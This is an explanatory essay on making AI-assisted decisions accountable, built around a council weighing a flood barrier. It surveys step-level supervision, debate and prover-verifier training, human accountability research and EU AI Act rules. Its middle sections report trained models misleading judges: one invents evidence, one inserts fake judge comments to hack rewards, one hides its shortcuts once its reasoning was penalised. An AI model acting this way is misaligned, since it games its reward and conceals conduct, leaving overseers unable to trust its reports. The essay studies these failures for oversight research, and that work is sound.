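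Omitted evidence is a harder problem. Suppose the model had also read a second engineer's report that put the yearly chance of a flood at 1.5%, but left it out of the record. Every figure in the record would match its source and every calculation would be correct, but using the 1.5% figure would cut the discounted benefit to 10.4 million, less than the barrier costs. A councillor can't find this omission by checking the record. Somebody else has to search the same documents, or the software has to keep its own list of what the model opened.

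The reasoning behind an answer also matters when a model makes many similar decisions. A model that screens applications could give an adequate reason for each rejection while holding applicants from one group to a stricter standard. No single justification would reveal this, so an auditor would have to submit matched applications that differed only in the applicant's group and compare the results.

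## What happens when models are trained to give checkable answers?

A council that wanted a deliberation protocol would probably put the steps in a prompt, and the model would fill them in using the habits it already had. Training can change those habits, but the model learns to do whatever the training rewards. That could be completing the record, or winning a judge's approval with either a sound argument or a trick.

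*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a small test of scoring a model on the format of its answers. A team at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the solver had to write numbered steps of limited length and lost points for breaking the format. The team hoped that short steps would be easier to judge, but accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell faster. The team suspects that the format took effort away from the mathematics, but didn't examine the solutions closely enough to confirm this.

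### Rewarding each step

Outcome supervision rewards a model for a correct final answer, while process supervision rewards it for each correct step. Suppose a model working on the flood barrier mistakenly doubles the yearly flood chance to 4% and halves the damage to 15 million. The errors cancel, so the expected loss is still correct at 0.6 million a year. Outcome supervision would fully reward this answer, but process supervision would penalise both errors.

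In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared checking each reasoning step with checking only the final answer. Final answers were about equally accurate either way, and checking only the answer needed less labelling, but checking steps improved the reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell to 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. Uesato and colleagues achieved this low error rate only when they used step labels or a learned scorer that imitated those labels.

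*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, found that step labels could improve final answers too. The researchers collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained one scoring model on these judgements and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution to 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. But the labels were expensive, and labellers can supply them only for steps they understand.

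Many developers now use rubrics, which list the things a good answer must contain. A rubric doesn't need a label for every line, but experts still have to write it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say they want to test rubrics in mathematics because the models they gave recent olympiad problems often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. A judge who correctly found a bad step would have learned little about whether the answer was wrong. With a rubric, the response would lose marks for the bad step itself.

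### A helpful writer, a deceptive writer and a weaker checker

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a model rewarded only for right answers to grade-school mathematics problems became accurate, but its solutions no longer looked like ones a person would write, and people with limited time struggled to judge them.

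To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept. As the helpful prover, it tried to write correct solutions, and as the "sneaky" prover, it tried to write wrong ones. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using samples from earlier rounds, and then trained the prover against the new verifier.

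Any solution that suited the prover's role received a higher reward than any that didn't, even if it was less convincing. The helpful prover was therefore rewarded less for a convincing wrong solution than for any correct one. Among its correct solutions, those the verifier found more convincing received higher rewards.

The method aims for completeness and soundness. It is complete if the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. It is sound if the verifier rejects every wrong solution a similar prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function, so it is only a guide to how real models behave.

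In the experiment, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training progressed. The solutions became well structured, although nobody had told the prover to use a particular layout. However, the prover remained less accurate than the model trained only to give right answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

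People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions because its errors became subtler. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, which a developer would have to keep out of use. Because the method needs an answer key, it couldn't be applied directly to a question such as whether to buy a flood barrier.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models by rewarding answers that people were likely to approve of, rather than answers known to be correct. People then judged the models' answers, with a few minutes for each question. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming problems. On the reading questions, the models learned to select or invent evidence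 for their answers. On the programming problems, their wrong programs often passed the simple tests that people tried.

Both experiments rewarded models for a judge's approval, but Kirchner and colleagues gave the helpful prover no reward when the judge approved a wrong answer. Without an answer key, a developer needs another way to avoid rewarding a model for the judge's mistakes, and debate is one candidate.

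### When a critic improves the judge's verdict

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most early experiments, including those by Kenton and colleagues, used models that hadn't been trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate copies of itself about stories. AI judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a consultant to persuade a judge without an opponent had no such effect. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier attempt at Anthropic, but accounts of the results differ. Kirchner and colleagues write that it made judges more accurate, while Arnesen and colleagues write that it produced no significant increase.

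Before using debate in training, a developer should know whether it makes the judge's verdicts more accurate, since those verdicts become the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. In debates, a second copy of the model, the critic, argued that the answer was right or wrong, whichever it believed. The weaker judge could see the whole problem.

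The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead in macro-F1 | Right verdicts that included the judge's own check (consultancy → debate) |
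|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Two of the five pairs didn't benefit, and in those the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less on its own once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. In all five pairs the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that wasn't enough for debate to help.

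In their online account, Elasky and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the true minimum is 2*n* − 1, because the subtree at the root contains all *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested testing three points with a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

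In another problem, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, confidently rejected the objection on the grounds that the program handled zero as a special case, although the program contained no such code.

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is useful in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A protocol might therefore get most of the benefit from a single objection by a separate copy of the model, if the objection is specific enough to check.

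The condition is at best a plausible hypothesis, because only five pairs were tested and those that benefited also contained the most capable models. The size of the benefit also depends on the prompt's wording. A simpler judge prompt halved debate's lead over consultancy for Qwen3.5-122B to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better with consultancy. Carro and colleagues likewise found that debate's effect on AI judges varied between models.

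### Better answers and worse criticism

More accurate verdicts at the start of training don't guarantee good results at the end, because the debaters keep adapting to the judge. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. As they had hoped, the proposer's accuracy rose more than with consultancy and less than with rewards based on the true answers.

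Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got much worse. In the longer debates, the sharp decline came after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then declared the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

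Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic points only when the judge rejected the solution and also gave it the last word. They suggest penalising criticism that the proposer can show is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Their results come from a single training run for each method, and they had refined the debate prompts more than the consultancy prompts.

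They also point out that a developer might tolerate bad criticism if the finished model only has to write proposals. Bad criticism would be a problem in a deliberation protocol, because the council reads the objections too. If every recommendation met a furious and baseless attack, the record would be no easier to judge than one with no objections.

The Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* had better results with stronger models and harder problems. Its baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model's ratings replace people's. The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the fraction of votes in favour. In debates, the critic earned the rest, so six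 votes in favour gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the true answers. It raised peak accuracy by only 2 points, but accuracy stayed near that peak as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak even though the judge's approval kept rising. This later difference matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

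Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge in a crude way, by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or an opponent. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Over the whole run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

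The critic also exploited the judge when the rules allowed it. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. The team fixed this by penalising critiques over a set limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words. They acknowledge that such limits can leave too little room to explain a subtle error, and they think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

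The experiment also tested instructions that conflicted with the rewards. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned points only when the judge rejected a solution. Another prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. After training, the solver ignored this and solved the problems about as well as one with the ordinary prompt, since right answers were easier to defend. The rewards overrode the instructions in both cases, so a protocol's rules on honesty may have little effect on a model trained for something else.

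It remains unclear how much debate a developer needs. The Google DeepMind team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver answer the critique helped with this judge, whereas Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals without training. The weak judge was also easy to bluff, and the critic routinely invented quotations when the solver could not reply.

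The evidence on whether the critic has to train alongside the solver is also mixed. The Google DeepMind team saw no benefit from a fixed critic in preliminary runs. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. But the study imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. This method can only select from what a model already writes, so it may miss tricks that a critic would learn in longer training.

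All these experiments used tasks with definite answers. The Google DeepMind team warns that AI judges may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when the question involves value judgements.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

If developers penalise a model for planning to cheat in its private reasoning, the model may cheat without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading, was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The model then used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

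Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the model's words would have seen a great improvement while its conduct was getting worse.

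In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the affected run to stop mentioning them. That run was small, however, and wasn't used to train any model that Google released.

Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same problem could affect a protocol's public record. If a developer deducts points whenever a model admits that its flood estimate is a guess, the model can avoid the penalty by finding better evidence or, more easily, by no longer admitting that it guessed. OpenAI's confessions avoid this by scoring the admission separately from the answer.

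### Judgement that can't be put into words

Some drawbacks of legible answers may be unavoidable. In *Limits to Legibility*, a 2022 LessWrong essay, Jan Kulveit uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to rate the resulting positions. A critic could inspect the moves it considered, but the ratings come from a vast number of past games and have no short explanation. Much human expertise is also hard to explain briefly. An expert who has to justify every judgement may drop the ones that are hard to explain, or invent reasons for them.

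The training experiments give this some support. Kirchner and colleagues' model lost some accuracy when it was trained to be legible, and the model that had to write numbered steps also did worse. But neither study shows that accuracy fell because the models could rely less on intuition, rather than because it is hard to train for two things at once.

One reply is that a model, like a mathematician, can find an answer by intuition and then look for an argument that a reader can check. This works less well for an engineer who has watched a river for 30 years and feels that it floods more easily than the records show.

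A protocol could accept a judgement based on experience without demanding an argument for it. The entry would label the estimate as based on experience and include the accuracy of similar past estimates. People trust AlphaGo's ratings because it wins, and they could trust an engineer or a model with a good record for the same reason. Omitting the reasons without such a record would be riskier, because a reader can't tell whether the estimate reflects insight, a mistake, or a shortcut that the model has learned not to mention.

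Track records take a long time to build when events are rare. In 1,000 years of records from similar towns, a yearly flood chance of 1.5% would produce about 15 floods, and a chance of 2% about 20. Luck could easily account for a difference of five, so even with that much evidence, the council couldn't reliably tell whose intuition about the river to trust.

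## When does a required justification hold anyone to account?

A council can demand reasons from its engineer as well as from a model, and psychologists have studied for decades how such demands affect people. Demanding reasons often doesn't improve the decision. The effect depends largely on who will hear the reasons and whether the person has already decided.

### Reasons given before and after a decision

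*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how having to answer to someone affects people's judgements. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, later discussed this work in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), saying that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People become more self-critical and try to anticipate reasonable objections when they expect to face an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and don't have to defend something they have already said or done. It also helps if they believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

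When people know what their audience thinks, they can just agree with it. Some return to their old opinion once the audience has gone. After making a decision they can't undo, people put most of their effort into working out why they were right and their critics wrong, which makes them more extreme and rigid. Tetlock calls this post-decisional bolstering.

The town's engineer could fill in the same form in two cases that give her different motives. Suppose she learns on Monday that she must explain her flood estimate on Friday to councillors whose views she doesn't know. She then has good reason to look for weaknesses in it. If the mayor has instead already announced the barrier and then asks her to justify the 2% figure she gave last month, she has reasons both to please the mayor and to defend herself.

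The benefits also depend on the task. *Accountability and the quality of regulatory judgment processes* (2022) found that accountability helped professional regulators recall information accurately and avoid giving too much weight to what they had seen most recently. But *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance, and sometimes worsened it, on tasks that were politically charged or in which chance played a large part. A decision about a flood barrier is likely to be politically charged and to depend heavily on chance.

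### Judging the process or the result

Process accountability means judging people by how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability means judging them by whether they were right. A deliberation protocol provides material for process accountability. The engineer's track record, if it were long enough, would allow outcome accountability.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, set out the arguments for judging intelligence analysts by their process and for judging them by their results. Judging results can punish a careful analyst for bad luck and reward a careless one for good luck. A correct warning can also look wrong because somebody acted on it and prevented the event. People also manipulate results. When the food company Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year, managers changed the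 timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to keep earnings growing steadily. But process rules can "ossify into bureaucratic rituals", and analysts may spend their energy convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for process in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. After 90 minutes of training, they worked under one of three randomly assigned scoring systems, which scored accuracy alone, process alone, or both with equal weight.

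Half of the process score measured activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their reasons. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful the reasons were and how well they reflected the training.

| Basis of the score in Chang and colleagues' study | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a written reason that led the reader to change a forecast |
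|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and accuracy | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Lower Brier scores are better. On the scale that Chang and colleagues used, always forecasting 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The gap between the process and accuracy groups widened during the tournament, but for individual forecasters it was much smaller (0.018) than the table suggests, and only just significant. Feedback may explain part of the gap, because the accuracy group received its scores as questions closed, about three times a month, while the process group received a detailed breakdown only at the end.

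Forecasters who weren't accountable for anything did much worse, at 0.411. But they had also received no feedback, and Chang and colleagues warn that this group was not well matched with the others.

When readers changed a forecast after reading a written reason, the change was an improvement 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. But among the three groups, the more often a group's reasons persuaded readers, the less accurate the group was. A council that compares models by the quality of their justifications could likewise rank less accurate models higher.

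The advantage of judging results may not extend to simple tasks. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments, including the forecasting tournament, and found no significant difference overall between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better on the six complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on the three simple ones, by almost a full standard deviation. Results varied widely within each category. The paper also lists another experiment with exactly the same group sizes as the tournament, which looks like a copying error, so the averages are only a rough guide.

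The council can't wait decades to learn whether the flood estimate was right, but it can check some of the other figures much sooner. The final construction bill will show whether the price was accurate, and a year of operation will test the estimate of maintenance costs. Combining such checks with a review of the reasoning would resemble the mixed condition in the tournament. Forecasters in that condition were almost as accurate as the accuracy group and almost as persuasive as the process group.

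### A standard procedure for weighing evidence

Intelligence agencies have long made people reason in fixed steps. Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

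Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, show that the result can be odd. Suppose five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another. The second hypothesis wins, although almost nothing supports it, because its negative scores add up to −1, while those of the first add up to −2.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a controlled test with 50 British analysts who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of training in ACH and then used it. The others used whatever approach they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was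 in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

| What analysts did in Dhami and colleagues' study | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Tested whether changed assumptions would alter the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 whose working allowed a comparison |
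| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 who gave an answer |

The procedure made the analysts' work more thorough in some respects, but they were no more likely to be right. One reason may be that ACH has no step for considering how common each tribe is. Using the published figures, someone who treated the four tribes as equally common but calculated everything else correctly would have put the Acanda, who make up only 5% of the population, slightly ahead of the Conda (36% to 33%). A complete and careful table could therefore have led to the wrong answer. The same could happen with a deliberation protocol that lacked a necessary step.

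A defender of ACH could object that the task was unusually unfavourable to it, and Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that the method departs from probability theory when some hypotheses start out much likelier than others. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Most analysts with ACH training didn't follow the method fully. Five counted only the evidence against each hypothesis, as it requires, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour, which was arguably more sensible.

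The mismatch between working and conclusion is more worrying for anyone who wants an accountable record. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a description of the method, recommends it to analysts who want to leave an "audit trail" showing how they reached a judgement. For nine of the 25 analysts, the working pointed to a different conclusion from the one they gave. Software could compare the two and send any mismatch back for an explanation.

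ACH has done no better in tests with less tidy evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates whether gang members or street artists had made some graffiti. The evidence came from informants of varying reliability and from background checks that used words such as "likely". People using ACH were no more consistent in their probabilities than people using no set technique. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covered six experiments and concluded that the method as a whole did little or nothing to improve judgement and might harm it, though some parts might help.

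### Separate estimates and an average

Researchers use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate") to collect estimates from experts. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate. The group then compares and discusses the estimates, each expert privately makes a new one, and a coordinator averages the results. The protocol sets these steps but lets experts reason however they like and doesn't require them to agree, whereas ACH prescribes how each person weighs the evidence.

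Mandel and colleagues provide some support for the averaging step, using the same 50 analysts. The probabilities analysts gave for the four tribes should have added to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without. Their estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, but this difference was not significant.

Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100% reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. An analyst who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points, which is less than the typical analyst's error even after the adjustment.

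Most of the improvement from averaging came with the first two or three people. Some of it was automatic, since averaging random numbers also reduced the error by pulling extreme figures towards the middle. But averaging the analysts' figures also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which didn't happen with random numbers. The analysts never discussed their estimates, so the experiment doesn't test the whole IDEA protocol.

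A council could use the method for the uncertain parts of its decision. Three engineers could each estimate the yearly chance of a flood before seeing the model's figure of 2%, and the council could record all four figures.

### What changes when a model gives the reasons

People prepare for questions partly because they want to avoid embarrassment or keep their jobs. A model has no reputation to protect, so telling it that a committee will scrutinise its answer doesn't give it the same motive. The instruction might still change the answer, since models respond to changes in wording, but researchers would have to measure that effect in models because studies of people can't establish it.

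Models can show some of the same faults as people, but for different reasons. People adopt the views of an audience they know, and training on human approval can teach a model to agree with its user. This is easier to remedy in a model, because the council can leave the mayor's promise out of the prompt but can't make the engineer forget it.

Outcome accountability carries over more directly. A developer can reward a model for accurate forecasts, and a council can stop using one that keeps getting construction costs wrong. Both need a record of what the model predicted, with dates and figures precise enough to score.

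The people who use the model do have reputations, so the research on accountability applies directly to them. An officer who has already recommended the barrier to the mayor may use the protocol's list of objections mainly to prepare replies. If an officer knows before she opens the chatbot that a colleague will question her about the barrier, she is more likely to look for problems while she can still change her mind.

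### The people around the record

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, June 2026 guidelines from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Helming and Marsh assign these duties to officials and political staff. The guidelines apply when a chatbot might influence how people frame a decision or which options they consider, so they normally wouldn't cover using one to copy data into a table.

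One named person, the owner, is responsible for how the team uses the chatbot and what the team accepts from it. The owner challenges the answers and keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or doubted, and whether the team considered other ways of framing the issue. Somebody else then checks the record and can send the work back. The whole team periodically reviews a sample of records for repeated problems.

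In one example, an official asks for the best way to reduce traffic congestion and the chatbot recommends charging drivers. When she asks again and mentions low-income commuters, it recommends more public transport. Both answers are defensible, so checking the facts wouldn't reveal that the recommendation depended on how she worded the question. The official had written down the main stakeholders and trade-offs before using the chatbot, so her manager can see what changed afterwards and ask why.

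Helming and Marsh don't require a fixed template, which makes records harder to compare but may also make them harder to fill in without thinking. They recognise that a checker may approve the work without really reviewing it, and suggest returning any record that doesn't show which prompts the owner used, what checks followed and what changed as a result. An owner could still invent a minor change to satisfy this rule. The checker would get better evidence by repeating one of the prompts with a different stated concern.

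Helming and Marsh also warn about checkers who lack expertise and accept an argument because it sounds convincing. They recommend sending such arguments to an expert where possible, or else stating how the team verified the claims that influenced its recommendation. Their guidelines set aside time for checking as part of the normal workflow, even under pressure. These precautions are sensible, but Helming and Marsh don't report testing whether teams that follow them make better decisions.

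A standard format can make a checker's job easier. If the crux appears in the same place in every recommendation to the council, a councillor with ten minutes can turn straight to it. The format can also help an auditor find out whether the same doubtful discount rate appears in 50 decisions. But once staff know that nobody reads the entries, they have little reason to fill them in carefully. One platform in Brandes's sample entered "empty" even though it had a legal duty to give reasons. A council could test its process by occasionally planting an error in a record and seeing whether the checker notices.

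Someone must also be able to impose a consequence. A checker who can only add a comment has less power than one who can delay the vote. The officer might have to explain a bad recommendation in public, and the supplier might lose the contract. The guidelines cover the staff in much more detail than the company that made the model. If a chatbot repeatedly leaves out discounting, the owner can learn to watch for the omission, but usually only the developer can correct the model. Blaming the owner alone would leave every other council that uses the model with the same problem.

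### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers several of these conditions for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in recruitment, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A log may show when someone used a system and what data it processed, but not the reason for the system's answer.

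Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, including by disregarding or overriding its output, and so that it helps them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to requiring a reader with the right to question the answer, although the wording doesn't guarantee them any particular amount of time to do so.

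Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, not the model, must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A general-purpose chatbot that helps a council assess a flood barrier would probably fall outside these rules, since the council isn't using it for one of the Act's listed high-risk purposes or to decide an individual's case.

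The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The start date may therefore have changed, and the Act's current consolidated text gives the one that applies.

None of these articles requires the model to produce a structured justification, and neither do AlgorithmWatch's guidelines, under which the human owner provides the record. The nearest equivalent is a 2007 US intelligence directive, quoted by Tetlock and Mellers, which requires human analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives where appropriate. A council that wanted the same from a model could put the requirement in its contract with the supplier, along with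 a right to test the answers and to end the contract if the answers repeatedly failed.
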